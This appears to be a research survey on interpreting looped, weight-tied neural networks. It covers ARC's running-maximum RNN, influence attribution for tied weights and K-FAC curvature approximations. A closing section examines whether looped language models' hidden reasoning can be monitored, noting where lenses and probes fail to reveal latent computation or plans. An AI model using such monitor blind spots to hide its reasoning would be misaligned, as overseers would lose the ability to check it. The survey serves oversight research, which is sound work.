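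| Input | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 1.3 | 0 | 1.3 |

Neuron 2 holds the maximum from one step earlier, and neuron 4 is active only when a new number beats it.

This can be proved for every list by induction. Let Mₜ be the larger of zero and the biggest of the first t inputs. Both neurons start at zero, so their sum is M₀ = 0. Suppose their sum is Mₜ after t steps. At the next step, with input x, neuron 2 becomes Mₜ and neuron 4 becomes ReLU(x − Mₜ) = max(x, Mₜ) − Mₜ = Mₜ₊₁ − Mₜ. The new sum is Mₜ₊₁, so the sum is correct after every step.

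Weight sharing makes the analysis easier here. An analyst checks one set of weights for one step, and the result holds for all ten steps, or for a thousand. In an untied network, the analyst would have to check the corresponding weights at every step, and a different pair of neurons might perform the computation each time.

ARC extended the group to neurons 6, 7 and 1. Neuron 7 measures how far the latest number falls below the running maximum. Neuron 6 does the same with a maximum that leaves out the number just before the latest, and neuron 1 with a maximum that leaves out the one before that. Such leave-one-out maxima are useful for this task because the maximum drops to the second-largest number only when the largest is left out. In the list 3, 7, 5, for example, leaving out each number in turn gives maxima of 7, 5 and 7. ARC used this idea to hand-build a network that computes all ten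 leave-one-out maxima and is 99% accurate.

In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) automatically converted trained recurrent networks into finite state machines, which are tables giving the next state for each current state and input, and then into Python code. This worked on 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks. The method also depends on the network applying the same weights at every step, which lets one table cover the whole computation. But a running maximum can take any positive value, so no finite table can represent it exactly. A program that performs the intended task perfectly also wouldn't show how often the network gets it wrong.

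### What is missing from the explanation

The hand-built network needs 22 neurons and the trained one has only 16, so the trained network can't be doing exactly the same thing. ARC has explained five of its neurons. Most of the other eleven are more densely connected, and ARC has not been able to match them with parts of the hand-built design.

The five explanations are also only approximate. If the weights that preserve the running maximum in neuron 2 were 0.99 instead of 1, a maximum set by the first number would lose 1% at each of the nine remaining steps and end up about 9% too low. If each step instead had its own weight, with independent errors of about 1%, the errors would partly cancel out, typically leaving a total error of about 3%. ARC has not worked out how such errors affect the answer, but reports that they become more significant for the more complicated neurons.

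The network's mistakes depend on these errors, so an analyst can't ignore them. Someone who knew only that the network computes leave-one-out maxima might predict an accuracy near 99%, but the true error rate is almost five times higher than that implies.

### Progress on ARC's challenge

ARC has challenged other researchers to estimate this network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does, and says success would be a major breakthrough. Because an estimate for one network might be close by luck, ARC suggests adding enough random noise to the weights to change the accuracy substantially, and averaging the squared error over many noisy copies. A better test, which takes more compute, would use networks trained from different random starts. ARC has released five such networks.

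Two readers posted partial analyses under the *AlgZoo* post. One found that the recurrent inputs to neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 depend almost linearly on the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with coefficients that change with the time since the largest appeared. This formula accounts for 99.2% of the variation. However, the reader derived it mostly by observing the network's states and could only partly explain how the weights produce them.

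Martin Keane set every number in each list except the two largest to zero, and the network always answered correctly on these simplified lists. The positions of the two remaining numbers make it fairly predictable when each neuron switches on and off. For each pair of positions, Keane could therefore drop the ReLUs and multiply the steps together into one linear map. The spectral radius of these maps is between 0.76 and 1.05 when the largest number comes before the second largest, and between 1.37 and 2.91 when it comes after.

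Someone replying to Keane asked for the analysis to be turned into an estimate of accuracy, which would mean deducing the correlations from the weights instead of measuring them. Keane's later method gets closer to that. But the network makes no mistakes on the simplified lists, so all of its errors on ordinary lists must involve the smaller numbers that Keane removed, and an accuracy estimate has to include the effects of those numbers.

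The posts ARC had listed by May 2026 include no solution, but they do include a public contest to improve its estimates for random feedforward networks. For partly trained networks, Wu and colleagues suggest splitting the weights into a random part and a structured part that training has selected. In Schuessler and colleagues' networks, however, the learned part depended on the random part.

Winer's overview for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes watching for structure as it forms during training and turning that structure into advice for an estimator, rather than dissecting large models by hand. This depends on explanations being not much harder to find than the behaviour they explain. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director puts the chance of that at "less than 50-50".

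### How much of the difficulty comes from weight sharing

Several obstacles to analyzing the 432-parameter network would remain even if every step had its own weights. An untied network can have dense connections and a number of linear pieces that grows exponentially with depth. Training would still make its weights depend on one another, and its small size would still be a problem for cumulant propagation. Wu and colleagues' conjectured error bound depends on the ratio L/n, which is 0.63 for ten steps and 16 neurons. With K = 3, the bound is about a quarter of the output's variance, times an unknown constant, even for random untied weights.

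Weight sharing helps analysis in some ways and hinders it in others. One induction covers every step, and there are fewer weights to examine. But the same error recurs at each step, and each neuron has to be useful throughout the computation with a single set of weights. Keane's analysis also shows that the steps differ in practice even though they share W, because different neurons are on at different steps. The matrices that Keane multiplies together therefore change from step to step.

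The obvious control is an untied network, with separate input and recurrent weights at each step, trained on the same ten-number task. Neither ARC nor the readers who took up its challenge have reported one. A version with 16 neurons would have 2,624 parameters, and one with six neurons would have 444, close to the original's 432. If both reached about 95% accuracy, researchers could apply the same estimator to all three networks and compare its error with that of sampling. If the estimator failed equally on all three, weight sharing would not be the main problem.

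An easier experiment could use ARC's scoring method. Researchers would unroll the trained network and add noise to W, using the same noise at every step in one set of copies and new noise at each step in another. The two sets would be almost identical, except that only the first would still have tied weights. Any consistent difference in the estimator's error between networks of similar accuracy would be due to sharing. However, this would test only small departures from a tied network, and an untied network trained from scratch might learn a completely different solution.

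Sesodia and colleagues' comparison of looped and untied transformers doesn't settle the question, because they were looking for intermediate steps, not estimating accuracy.

### Equal performance, different solutions

Even a complete explanation of one network might not apply to another trained on the same task. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained 3,400 recurrent networks on four tasks from neuroscience: remembering the latest pulse on each of several channels, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, generating sine waves, and tracking position from a series of movements. For each setting, they trained 50 networks from different random starts until the networks reached similar losses.

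They then measured how much the networks differed in behaviour, dynamics and weights. To compare behaviour, they doubled the length of the trial or delay and calculated how widely the networks' errors varied. To compare dynamics, they fitted a linear rule to how each network's state changed over time and compared the rules, allowing for rotations. To compare weights, they measured the distance between recurrent matrices after matching up the neurons as well as possible.

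Networks with similar losses could differ in all three, and the size of the differences depended on the task and the training.

| Change | Differences in dynamics | Differences in weights | Differences in behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | smaller | larger | smaller |
| Stronger feature learning | smaller | larger | larger |
| Wider network | smaller | smaller | smaller |
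| Penalty favouring low-rank or sparse weights | smaller | smaller | smaller |

The result for width comes from experiments that held the strength of feature learning constant. In ordinary training, widening a network often weakens feature learning, which can make the dynamics more varied.

Harder tasks seem to leave fewer workable ways to compute the answer, but many different weight matrices can still implement each way. An explanation in terms of fixed points or cycles may therefore apply to other networks even when one in terms of particular weights does not. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang and Rajan (2026) recommend harder tasks, larger networks or these penalties to researchers looking for mechanisms that networks share.

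He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, found similar variety in 30 small recurrent networks that tracked whether the number of ones in a list was odd or even with 100% accuracy. They replaced some neurons' states with those from a run on another list, and looked for the smallest set of neurons for which this switched the output to the other list's answer more than 90% of the time. That set contained two neurons in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. In one network, it shrank from four neurons to three during training while accuracy stayed at or near 100%.

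This variety also appears in networks without tied weights. He and colleagues also examined ten training runs of Pythia-160m, an ordinary transformer, on a task that involves working out which person a sentence refers to. All ten versions were between 91% and 99% accurate. By a similar test, one attention head was enough to carry the answer in two versions, four versions needed two heads, and three needed three. In the remaining version, the smallest set the researchers found had five heads.

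An average over many networks can therefore describe any one of them poorly. The 30 parity networks need 2.7 neurons on average, but predicting three for every network would be wrong for eleven of them. Averaging the weights can be much worse. If the two neurons in ARC's hand-built two-number network are swapped, the network still works perfectly, but U becomes (−1, 1) and the columns of V also swap. When the two versions are averaged, U and V are all zeros, so the resulting network scores both positions zero for every input.

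ARC's challenge avoids this problem because it averages only the scores. The estimator makes a separate prediction from each network's own weights, so it can succeed even if every network works differently. An analyst who explained the original 432-parameter network by hand would have to check how much of the explanation applied to each of the five others. ARC expects networks trained this way to be fairly similar, but it has not analysed them. They have only 16 neurons each, which makes them narrower than any in Huang and colleagues' study of width, where the narrowest networks varied most.

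## Crediting one weight that is used many times

An analyst who can't explain a whole network may still want to know which weights produced an answer, or which training examples taught the network to give it. Many methods for finding this out use a derivative, which for a tied weight is an exact sum over all its uses and is easy to split by loop. Methods that also need the curvature of the training loss are harder to apply, because their usual approximation leaves out products between different uses.

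### When two uses cancel

Consider a one-neuron looped network that receives the same input e in both of its loops:

h₁ = w h₀ + e, h₂ = w h₁ + e

Let w = 0.5, h₀ = 1 and e = −1. Then h₁ is −0.5 and the output h₂ is −1.25. In the first loop, the weight multiplies h₀, and the result is multiplied by w again in the second loop, so this use contributes 1 × 0.5 = +0.5 to the derivative of the output with respect to w. In the second loop, the weight multiplies h₁, so this use contributes −0.5. The two contributions cancel, so the total derivative is zero even though both uses affect the output.

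Larger changes to w alter h₂ as follows.

| Change to w | First loop only | Second loop only | Both loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise by 0.1 | +0.05 | −0.05 | +0.01 |
| Set to zero | −0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

The zero derivative correctly predicts that a small change to the weight will barely move the output, but it doesn't mean the weight is unused. The second row also shows that the weight's effects in single loops need not add up to its effect in all of them, because the first use changes the state that the second one acts on.

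Editing the stored weight produces the effect in the last column. To get one of the other two effects, a researcher has to unroll the network and override a single copy of w, and making that edit permanent would untie the weights. Activation patching can target one loop without this workaround because it changes a state instead of a weight. For example, adding 0.1 to h₁ raises h₂ by 0.05 and leaves the first loop unchanged.

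Training also changes the stored weight, so what a model learns from its errors in one loop affects all the others. This can be an advantage. In *From Growing to Looping*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned looped models to track the values of variables, after untying the weights in some of them. The untied models did consistently worse, despite having more weights to adjust.

### Splitting a training example's influence by loop

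TracIn, a method from 2020, estimates how much training on one example helped a model with another. It uses several checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, and computes

score = sum over checkpoints of η × (gradient on the training example) · (gradient on the test example)

where η is the learning rate. A positive score means that a training step on the first example tends to reduce the loss on the second.

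*Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues, 2026) divides this score among the loops. It writes the test example's gradient as a sum with one part for each loop, then multiplies each part by the whole training gradient. The loop scores add up exactly to the TracIn score for the repeated block. In the two-loop example, suppose the test loss is h₂ plus a constant, the training gradient is 2 and the learning rate is 0.1. The loop scores are +0.1 and −0.1, so they cancel and TracIn gives zero. The method can also split the training gradient instead, or split both gradients to give a score for every pair of loops.

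The main constraint is memory, since a model with 100 million shared weights and 32 loops has 3.2 billion gradient entries per example. Kaissis and colleagues compress the gradient of each weight matrix to 2,048 numbers during backpropagation. On a 135-million-parameter model with 32 loops, the compressed loop scores were off by about 4%, and a single graphics card could process 40 examples at a time instead of four.

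The researchers tried the method on three kinds of model. One had learned to tell whether a list contains an odd or even number of ones, using one loop per digit. On the input 0101…, its loop scores rose and fell with a period of four loops, and the researchers then found that its state cycled among four values. The period fits the task, because the running parity of this input repeats 0, 1, 1, 0. A lookup table based on the four states gave the right answer for about 93% of ordinary 40-digit inputs. A single TracIn score has no period, so it would not have given them a reason to look for a cycle.

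On Sudoku, the influence of training puzzles lasted into later loops for harder test puzzles, which also gained the most from extra loops. The difficulty of the training puzzles mattered much less. On hard test puzzles, the last 16 of 32 loops accounted for 25.3% of the influence of hard training puzzles and 24.3% of the influence of easy ones, a statistically significant but very small difference.

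The third model was a 328-million-parameter chat model trained with four loops on average. On maths word problems, the last loop usually accounted for at least half of the total influence, whether the model ran for two loops or 16. Kaissis and colleagues suggest that the model internally counts its loops, since it seems to detect the last few. A simpler explanation is that backpropagation passes through every later loop before reaching an earlier one. If each loop halves the signal, the last loop gets about half of the total, the one before it a quarter, and so on, however many loops there are. Any model whose loop shrinks small differences could produce this pattern without counting. A low score for an early loop may therefore mean only that later loops have weakened its effect.

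Kaissis and colleagues mention detecting cancellation as one use of their method, but their main experiments don't measure how often it happens in trained models. They also caution that these scores measure how well gradients align, so removing a training example may not change the model's behaviour as predicted.

### Influence functions and curvature

TracIn treats every direction in the space of weights alike. Influence functions also account for how firmly the rest of the training data hold the weights in place. With N training examples, they estimate that removing example z would change the loss on a test example z′ by

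(1/N) × ∇ℓ(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss and H is the curvature matrix, which contains the second derivatives of the training loss. If the curvature is high in some direction, moving the weights that way would hurt many other examples, so removing one example moves them only a little.

A layer with a million weights has a trillion entries in its part of H. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or K-FAC, replaces them with two matrices of about a million entries each, which take far less computation to invert. *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Martens and Grosse, 2015) developed the method to speed up training, and Grosse and colleagues later used it to compute influence functions for large language models.

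K-FAC starts from a close relative of H that needs no second derivatives with respect to the weights, and it ignores interactions between layers. Within a layer, let a be the list of activations coming in and g the derivatives of the loss with respect to the values W a that the layer computes. The gradient for the weights is then g aᵀ, so each entry of the curvature matrix is an average of four factors. K-FAC splits this average in two:

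average of aᵢ aⱼ gₖ gₗ ≈ (average of aᵢ aⱼ) × (average of gₖ gₗ)

The split is exact if products of activations are statistically independent of products of gradients. The averages are over examples, with the weights fixed, so this assumption differs from the one in random-weight theory and doesn't depend on whether the weights of different layers are related. Martens and Grosse show that the error consists of third- and fourth-order cumulants, which vanish if the activations and gradients are jointly Gaussian. They doubt that the approximation is ever exact under realistic conditions, but it captured the coarse structure of the matrix for a small digit classifier.

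### What K-FAC leaves out when weights are tied

With T loops, the gradient for a tied matrix is g₁a₁ᵀ + … + g_T a_Tᵀ. Multiplying this sum by itself gives T² terms, only T of which pair a loop with itself. With four loops, 12 of the 16 terms link different loops.

*Natural continual learning* (2021) sets out the simplest derivation for recurrent networks. Besides separating activations from gradients, it assumes that the relationship between two steps depends only on how far apart they are, and that different steps are uncorrelated. The last assumption removes every term that links two steps. *Efficient Approximations of the Fisher Matrix in Neural Networks* (2022) notes that K-FAC needs a similar pair of extra assumptions for convolutional networks, which reuse their weights across the positions of an image.

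K-FAC also drops the terms between layers in an untied network, but this does less damage because those terms lie outside each layer's own part of the curvature matrix. In a tied network, the terms between loops belong to the same weights, so dropping them changes the curvature K-FAC assigns to those weights.

Both extra assumptions are doubtful for looped language models. In many of these models, activations settle and become nearly identical in successive loops, rather than uncorrelated. In Kaissis and colleagues' chat model, influence grew roughly geometrically towards the last loop, which suggests that gradients in early and late loops have quite different sizes.

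Martens, Ba and Johnson (2018), in *Kronecker-factored Curvature Approximations for Recurrent Neural Networks*, keep some of the missing terms by treating the steps as a chain. If uₜ is the contribution of step t to the gradient, their model, as *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) summarises it, is

uₜ = Ψ uₜ₋₁ + random noise

where the matrix Ψ has a spectral radius below 1. Correlations then fade with distance instead of being zero. The difference can be large. Suppose that a single weight's contributions average zero, are equally variable in every loop and have a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring loops. Over eight loops, the mean square of their sum is 6.2 times what independent loops would give. A calculation that assumes independence would underestimate the curvature by that factor and could greatly exaggerate a training example's influence through this weight.

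*Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature for Modern Neural Network Architectures* (Eschenhagen et al., 2023) points out that ordinary transformers also share weights, because each layer applies the same matrices to every token. Earlier K-FAC work on transformers, including the work on influence functions, dropped the terms between tokens without discussing the omission. Looping therefore adds a second kind of weight sharing to one that K-FAC already handled only roughly.

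Eschenhagen and colleagues distinguish two versions of K-FAC. K-FAC-expand treats each use of a weight as a separate training example. K-FAC-reduce adds up the activations over all uses, separately adds up the gradients, and multiplies the two sums. They derive K-FAC-expand for networks that make a separate prediction for each use, such as a language model that predicts at every token, and K-FAC-reduce for networks that combine the uses before the output, such as an image classifier that averages over patches. Researchers can apply either version in both settings. A looped language model that is scored only after its last loop resembles the first setting because it predicts at every token, and the second because all the loops contribute to a single prediction for each token.

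The one-neuron network shows how much the choice can matter. If the loss is half the squared error, the exact curvature for a single example is the square of the total derivative.

| Case | Exact | K-FAC-expand | K-FAC-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two uses that cancel | 0 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Same activation (1) and gradient (0.5) in both loops | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

For a single example, K-FAC-reduce is exact whenever the activation is the same in every loop, which makes it promising for models whose activations settle. However, Eschenhagen and colleagues' proof of exactness covers only linear networks that add or average the results of the separate uses. It doesn't cover looped networks, because they feed each result into the next use.

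In the training experiments, K-FAC-expand and K-FAC-reduce performed almost equally well. A graph network reached its target in about 16,100 steps with K-FAC-expand and 15,600 with K-FAC-reduce, compared with 31,900 for the standard method. The two differed more when the researchers used the curvature to choose how strongly to regularise an image classifier. Without data augmentation, the test loss was 0.42 with K-FAC-expand and 0.70 with K-FAC-reduce. Influence functions are probably closer to this second use, because an influence estimate has no later steps to correct its errors, as training does.

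### Which tools need a new derivation

Standard software computes exact derivatives for shared weights. A method that uses full gradients or full curvature therefore still gives the right total for a looped model, and needs extra bookkeeping only if the researcher wants separate results for each loop. But a method needs a new derivation if it saves computation by assuming that different uses of a weight are unrelated.

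| Tool | What a looped model requires |
|---|---|
| Activation patching, derivatives with respect to a state | a loop number for each state |
| Derivatives with respect to a weight, TracIn | storing each loop's part of the sum |
| Influence functions with exact curvature | no change for the total |
| Influence functions with K-FAC | a new approximation for the terms between loops |

Splitting an influence function by loop is harder than splitting TracIn. The influence formula is linear in the test gradient, so inserting each loop's part separately gives scores that add up to the total. But the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, depends on all the loops together, so the score for the third loop also reflects the curvature from the others. Kaissis and colleagues chose TracIn partly because they saw no clear way to get an equally interpretable split from the inverse curvature.

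### Swapping layers

Kapl and colleagues tested whole layers instead of single weights. They compared four language models that each run 24 layers per token. The first was an ordinary transformer. The second was depth-grown, meaning its developers started with a shallow network, repeatedly copied layers in the middle, and then let the copies train separately. The third ran four opening layers, looped four middle layers four times, and then ran four closing layers. The fourth looped a single block of four layers six times.

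Swapping a single layer in the middle hurt the fully looped model far more than the other three models, both at predicting the last word of a passage and at tracking variables. Swapping groups of two layers had a similar effect. Kapl and colleagues conclude that the fully looped model is more sensitive to the order of its layers.

Swapping two layers in a looped model's stored weights swaps them in every loop, which puts many more steps out of order than a single swap in a feedforward network. A larger effect from the swap therefore doesn't show that each layer of the looped model matters more.

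| Model | Layers with their own weights | Steps out of order if two stored layers trade places |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary or depth-grown | 24 | 2 of 24 |
| Looped in the middle | 12 | 8 of 24 |
| Fully looped | 4 | 12 of 24 |

Kapl and colleagues don't say whether they swapped layers in every loop or at a single point in the unrolled network. If they swapped them in every loop, they disrupted the fully looped model six times as much as the ordinary one.

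Even a swap at a single point does not measure importance, because exchanging two identical layers would have no effect, however essential they were. In a model with only four unique layers, each one probably has to do a different job, whereas neighbouring layers in a 24-layer model can be fairly similar. The fully looped block also has to take in the token vectors and prepare the final prediction. In the model looped in the middle, separate layers do this.

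That model repeats its middle block four times but was about as robust as the ordinary transformer, so tied weights alone don't explain the fragility. To separate the remaining explanations, researchers could swap the same two layers in one loop at a time and then in all six. They could also measure each layer's importance by removing it from a single loop. If a swap in one loop did no more harm than a swap in the ordinary transformer, most of the difference would come from repeating the disruption.

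## Whether intermediate states can be read for oversight

Developers and safety researchers often check a language model by reading the reasoning it writes before its answer. A looped model can do some of its reasoning in repeated passes that produce no text, so this check misses it. Overseeing that reasoning would require reading the model's internal states. Researchers have recovered intermediate results from looped language models in some cases, but failing to find a result in a state is weak evidence that it isn't there.

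### How a lens works

A language model's output layer multiplies the final state by a table of weights, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The simplest lens, called the logit lens, applies this layer to an earlier state h:

scores = W_out × norm(h)

where norm rescales the state to a standard length.

The logit lens computes token scores by applying the output layer to an intermediate state h. The output layer learned to decode final states, so these scores are meaningful only if h represents tokens in the same way. Suppose a state has two numbers, which the output layer uses as the scores for "yes" and "no", in that order. If the remaining layers swap the two numbers, an intermediate state of (0, 3) leads to the answer "yes", but the lens gives "no". A probe trained on labelled examples would learn the swap.

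Looped models partly avoid this problem because every loop ends at the same point in the network. This doesn't help with states in the middle of a loop, but researchers can read those with a coda lens, which first runs the state through the model's closing layers, or a Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues developed for ordinary transformers. A Jacobian lens multiplies the state h by the derivative of a later state with respect to h, averaged over many texts. This approximates the effect of the layers in between. In the two-number example, the derivative is exactly the swap.

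### Looking for hidden arithmetic in Huginn

In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked whether Huginn works through arithmetic step by step inside its loops. They prompted it to give only the final answer to questions such as (9 + 8) × 2, and ran it for 16 loops. Its repeated block has four layers, R1 to R4. For 100 questions, they decoded the state after every layer and counted how many of the top five tokens could begin a number.

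| Layer | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| R1 and R2 | many numbers | almost none |
| R3 | many numbers | some |
| R4 | almost none | almost all numbers |

Decoding the same R4 state produced "friendships" and "impulse" with the logit lens but 6, 5, 1, 7 and 2 with the coda lens. Lu and colleagues suggest that R4 is different because its output goes to both the next loop and the closing layers. The closing layers never receive the output of R1 or R2 in normal use, so it is not surprising that they fail to decode those states.

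The main test used 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly, with single-digit intermediate and final results. If Huginn calculated 2 × 3 + 1 step by step, 6 should rise in the ranking before 7. Instead, the intermediate and final results both rose quickly in the early loops, and the final result generally ranked higher. In most examples their order reversed at around the sixth loop, which the researchers did not explain.

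Extra loops also improved accuracy only slightly on grade-school maths problems. Without written reasoning, Huginn solved 3.1% of them with four loops and 4.9% with 32, and did no better with up to 256. It solved 24.9% when it wrote out its reasoning.

These results are limited evidence against hidden reasoning in general. Huginn got only 19% of the arithmetic questions right, so it may not have had a reliable procedure for the researchers to find. They also compared the two digits with the word "the". A digit that appears nowhere in the calculation would have been a better comparison, since all digits may rise once the model is predicting a number. Lu and colleagues say their tools could have missed subtler reasoning, and they recommend activation patching.

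Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, fitted Jacobian lenses to Huginn and Ouro-2.6B. When the prompt asked about the currency of the country with the Eiffel Tower, "French" was readable in Huginn by the third loop, although the word was not in the prompt. When the prompt described a country shaped like a boot, Ouro's first loop showed "boots", "footwear" and "shoe", and its second showed "Italy". On a similar question about what currency that country used before 2002, Huginn showed almost no trace of Italy and wrongly answered the euro, while Ouro correctly answered the lira.

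Wang and Reid also tested whether such concepts affect the answer. They replaced one concept with another partway through the computation and checked whether the answer changed to match. It did in 38% of trials with Ouro, 42% with the ordinary transformer Qwen3.6-27B, and 13% with Huginn, which had answered only 44% of the questions correctly without any intervention. The 38% rate in Ouro required replacing the concept in loops 2 to 4. Replacing it only in loop 2 reduced the rate to 21%, because later loops often restored the original answer. Later loops could also undo an attempt to correct a bad intermediate state in such a model.

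### Telling a missing answer from an unreadable one

Lam-Muir (2026), in *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, studied a looped model with 30 million parameters that had learned 2,000 invented facts and could follow chains of up to ten of them. The correct answer typically reached the top of the ranking in the first loop for one-fact questions and in the fourth for ten-fact questions. The intermediate entities never ranked high enough in any loop to meet a threshold set in advance. When the answer arrived, its lead over the next token typically grew by about 6 to 8 points in a single loop. A monitor that relied on the output layer would have found the final answer but no partial results before it. However, Lam-Muir reports no trained probes for the intermediate entities, so the states may have held them in a different form.

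The path-following experiment by Sesodia and colleagues shows how to tell these possibilities apart. They applied a logit lens and trained probes to the same models. The lens revealed every hop in only one training run for each number of loops tested, but on four-hop questions the probes detected every hop in most runs. Someone using only the lens would have concluded that most of the models skipped the steps.

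A probe needs its own checks because it might learn to work out the answer from other information in the state. Sesodia and colleagues subtracted the accuracy of probes trained on shuffled labels from that of their own probes, and found that probes on an untrained model stayed within 0.8 percentage points of chance. They then confirmed by patching that the model used the states the probes had decoded. They suggest that Lu and colleagues may have found so little in Huginn partly because they relied on lenses. Huginn's training may also be a reason, since the number of loops varied and the task had no fixed intermediate steps.

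The same comparison can also show that an answer is gone. In the unmodified Ouro-2.6B, the output scored 64.2% and a linear probe on the same states scored 67.4%. When Viakhirev and colleagues removed the normalisation between the model's loops, its accuracy fell to zero. A new linear probe on the modified model's states scored 55.6%, barely above the 51.9% it scored with shuffled labels, so replacing the output layer with another linear one would not have recovered the answer.

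| Lens | Trained probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| finds the answer | finds the answer | the state represents it much as the final state does |
| finds nothing | finds the answer | the state represents it differently |
| finds nothing | finds nothing | the answer is absent, or a linear probe cannot decode it |

This method requires labelled examples of what the probe should find, which seriously limits its use for oversight because a developer may not know in advance what to look for. A Jacobian lens needs no labels, but it measures only how a state influences later ones. If a model holds information without using it, the lens gives almost no signal. Wang and Reid asked three models to bring an unrelated concept to mind, and the lens showed no trace of it in any of them. It could not distinguish a model that had ignored the request from one that held the concept without using it.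 For the same reason, it might miss a plan that was not yet affecting the output.

### How training at every loop affects a lens

Ouro's training scores the prediction at the end of every loop. Huginn's training scores only the last loop, but the number of loops varies, so its output layers learn to decode states from many depths. Wang and Reid measured how often the logit lens prediction matched the token each model then produced.

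| Where the lens was applied | Agreement with the token written |
|---|---|
| Ouro, middle of a loop | 1–7% |
| Ouro, end of a loop | 64–71% |
| Huginn, throughout the loops | 15–25% |
| Qwen, layers 8 to 40 of 64 | at most 9% |

The effect in Ouro is very local. At the end of the third loop, the lens's prediction matched the model's final one for 92% of tokens. One layer before the end of the fourth loop, it matched for 71%, even though that layer is closer to the output.

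Training at every loop therefore lets a lens read the model's current prediction accurately, but the lens may not show how the model reached that prediction. In the boot example, the second and third loops both contained "Italy", but no average linear map carried the concept from one to the other. Wang and Reid think each loop converts its results into a next-token prediction and the following loop recomputes the concept. A monitor for Ouro would need to read the middle of each loop as well as the end.

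Some models also have a halting gate, a small component that decides when to stop looping. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, point out that the gate usually affects training too. If qₜ is the probability of stopping at loop t and ℓₜ is the prediction error there, training minimises

q₁ℓ₁ + q₂ℓ₂ + … + q_T ℓ_T

plus a penalty that keeps the probabilities close to a chosen distribution. If the gate gives the first loop a probability of 0.03, errors there contribute little and training does little to make that state readable. A lens may then fail at the first loop because of the gate, whatever the state contains.

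Popescu and colleagues separated the two roles by training small models with fixed weights on the loops and adding a stopping rule afterwards. Simple rules, such as stopping once the model is confident enough, often matched or beat learned gates. A gate that keeps the model looping is also poor evidence that the model is still computing its answer. Olszowiec and colleagues found that Ouro's gates signaled a stop 3.2 to 4.1 loops after the model's top token had last changed. For LoopUS, a looped model converted from Qwen3, the delay was 16.6 loops.

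Luo and Yu (2026), in *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*, found that Huginn and Ouro can already rank the final answer first while the candidates' scores are still changing. A monitor that recorded only the top-ranked token would miss those changes.

### What the output layer cannot detect

Training with a prediction error at every loop still trains only the parts of the state that affect the output. *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough* (Sharma and Vu, 2026) demonstrates this with the length of the state vector. Many output layers rescale the state before decoding it, so multiplying the state by ten changes none of the scores. The prediction error at that loop therefore does not directly constrain the length.

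The state's length still affects later loops. A loop that adds an update of length 10 at right angles to the state turns a state of length 100 by about 6 degrees, but a state of length 10,000 by only 0.06 degrees.

Sharma and Vu trained language models with 44 and 129 million parameters, four loops and no normalisation between loops. Although training scored the predictions from every loop, the average length of the final state vectors reached about 39,000 and 56,000. A small penalty on length reduced these averages to 17 and 22. In the models with very long states, predictions barely changed after the first loop because later loops had lost most of their ability to change the answer. Someone using a lens might wrongly conclude that the model had solved the problem early.

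In these models the state's length carried little useful information, since resetting it during a run raised the prediction error by at most 0.0055. But a lens that normalises the state would miss any information a model did store in its length. Ouro normalises the state between loops, which removes this source of hidden change.

### Five measurements on eight models

Olszowiec and colleagues made the broadest comparison so far, covering eight models from four families. They use the term "re-read loops" for models with input injection and "carry loops" for models without it. After the first loop, a carry loop holds the prompt only in its running state.

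| Family | Models | Type | Loops in training | Loops run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro | 1.4B and 2.6B, each also in a reasoning-tuned "Thinking" version | carry | 4 | 6 |
| LoopUS | 1.7B | carry | up to 20 | up to 20 |
| Parcae | 1.3B | re-read | 8 on average | 8 |
| Raven | Huginn | re-read | 32 on average | 16 |
| Raven | retrofitted OLMo-2 | re-read | 16 on average | 16 |

The five measurements, called lenses, cover whether the state settles, when the top token becomes final, which loop predicts best, whether attention heads change roles, and how the model responds to noise. Despite the name, not all of them decode states. All of them use the model's own components, without trained probes.

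Even when a model's state settles, its top token can change in earlier loops. Huginn's state settled for almost every token, but its top token changed 1.4 to 1.7 times on average along the way, more than in any other model. After one loop, 33% of its answer tokens had their final value, and the share reached 90% after 8 to 11 loops. LoopUS also started at 33% but reached 96% after two loops. In the other six models, 76% to 89% of answer tokens had their final value after the first loop.

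Much of any text is easy to predict, however, so the minority of tokens that change later could include the important ones. Harder problems did not produce visibly more work, as the number of changes in the top token differed by less than 0.08 per token between the easiest and hardest levels of a maths test.

Olszowiec and colleagues measured how accurately each loop predicted the next token of a prompt. On maths prompts, Huginn's accuracy rose from 45.4% to 62.0%, while Parcae and the retrofitted OLMo-2 gained 2 to 4 points before levelling off. The base Ouro models were most accurate at loop 3 or 4 and got worse when run beyond their training depth. The Thinking versions were usually most accurate at loop 1 or 2. In the smaller Thinking model, looping changed 9.1% of token predictions from right to wrong and 7.0% from wrong to right. But the Thinking models were trained further to write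 out reasoning, so their poor prediction of prompts doesn't show that looping harms their answers.

For 3% to 11% of prompt tokens, an earlier loop predicted correctly but the last loop did not. But a majority vote across loops never beat the best single loop, so a monitor could not recover the lost answers just by counting votes.

### Noise, refusals and the prompt

In the study's main safety test, Olszowiec and colleagues added random noise to the state that enters the loop. They measured the noise relative to the size of that state, so a noise level of 2 means the noise is twice as large as the state.

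| Noise | Carry loops | Re-read loops |
|---|---|---|
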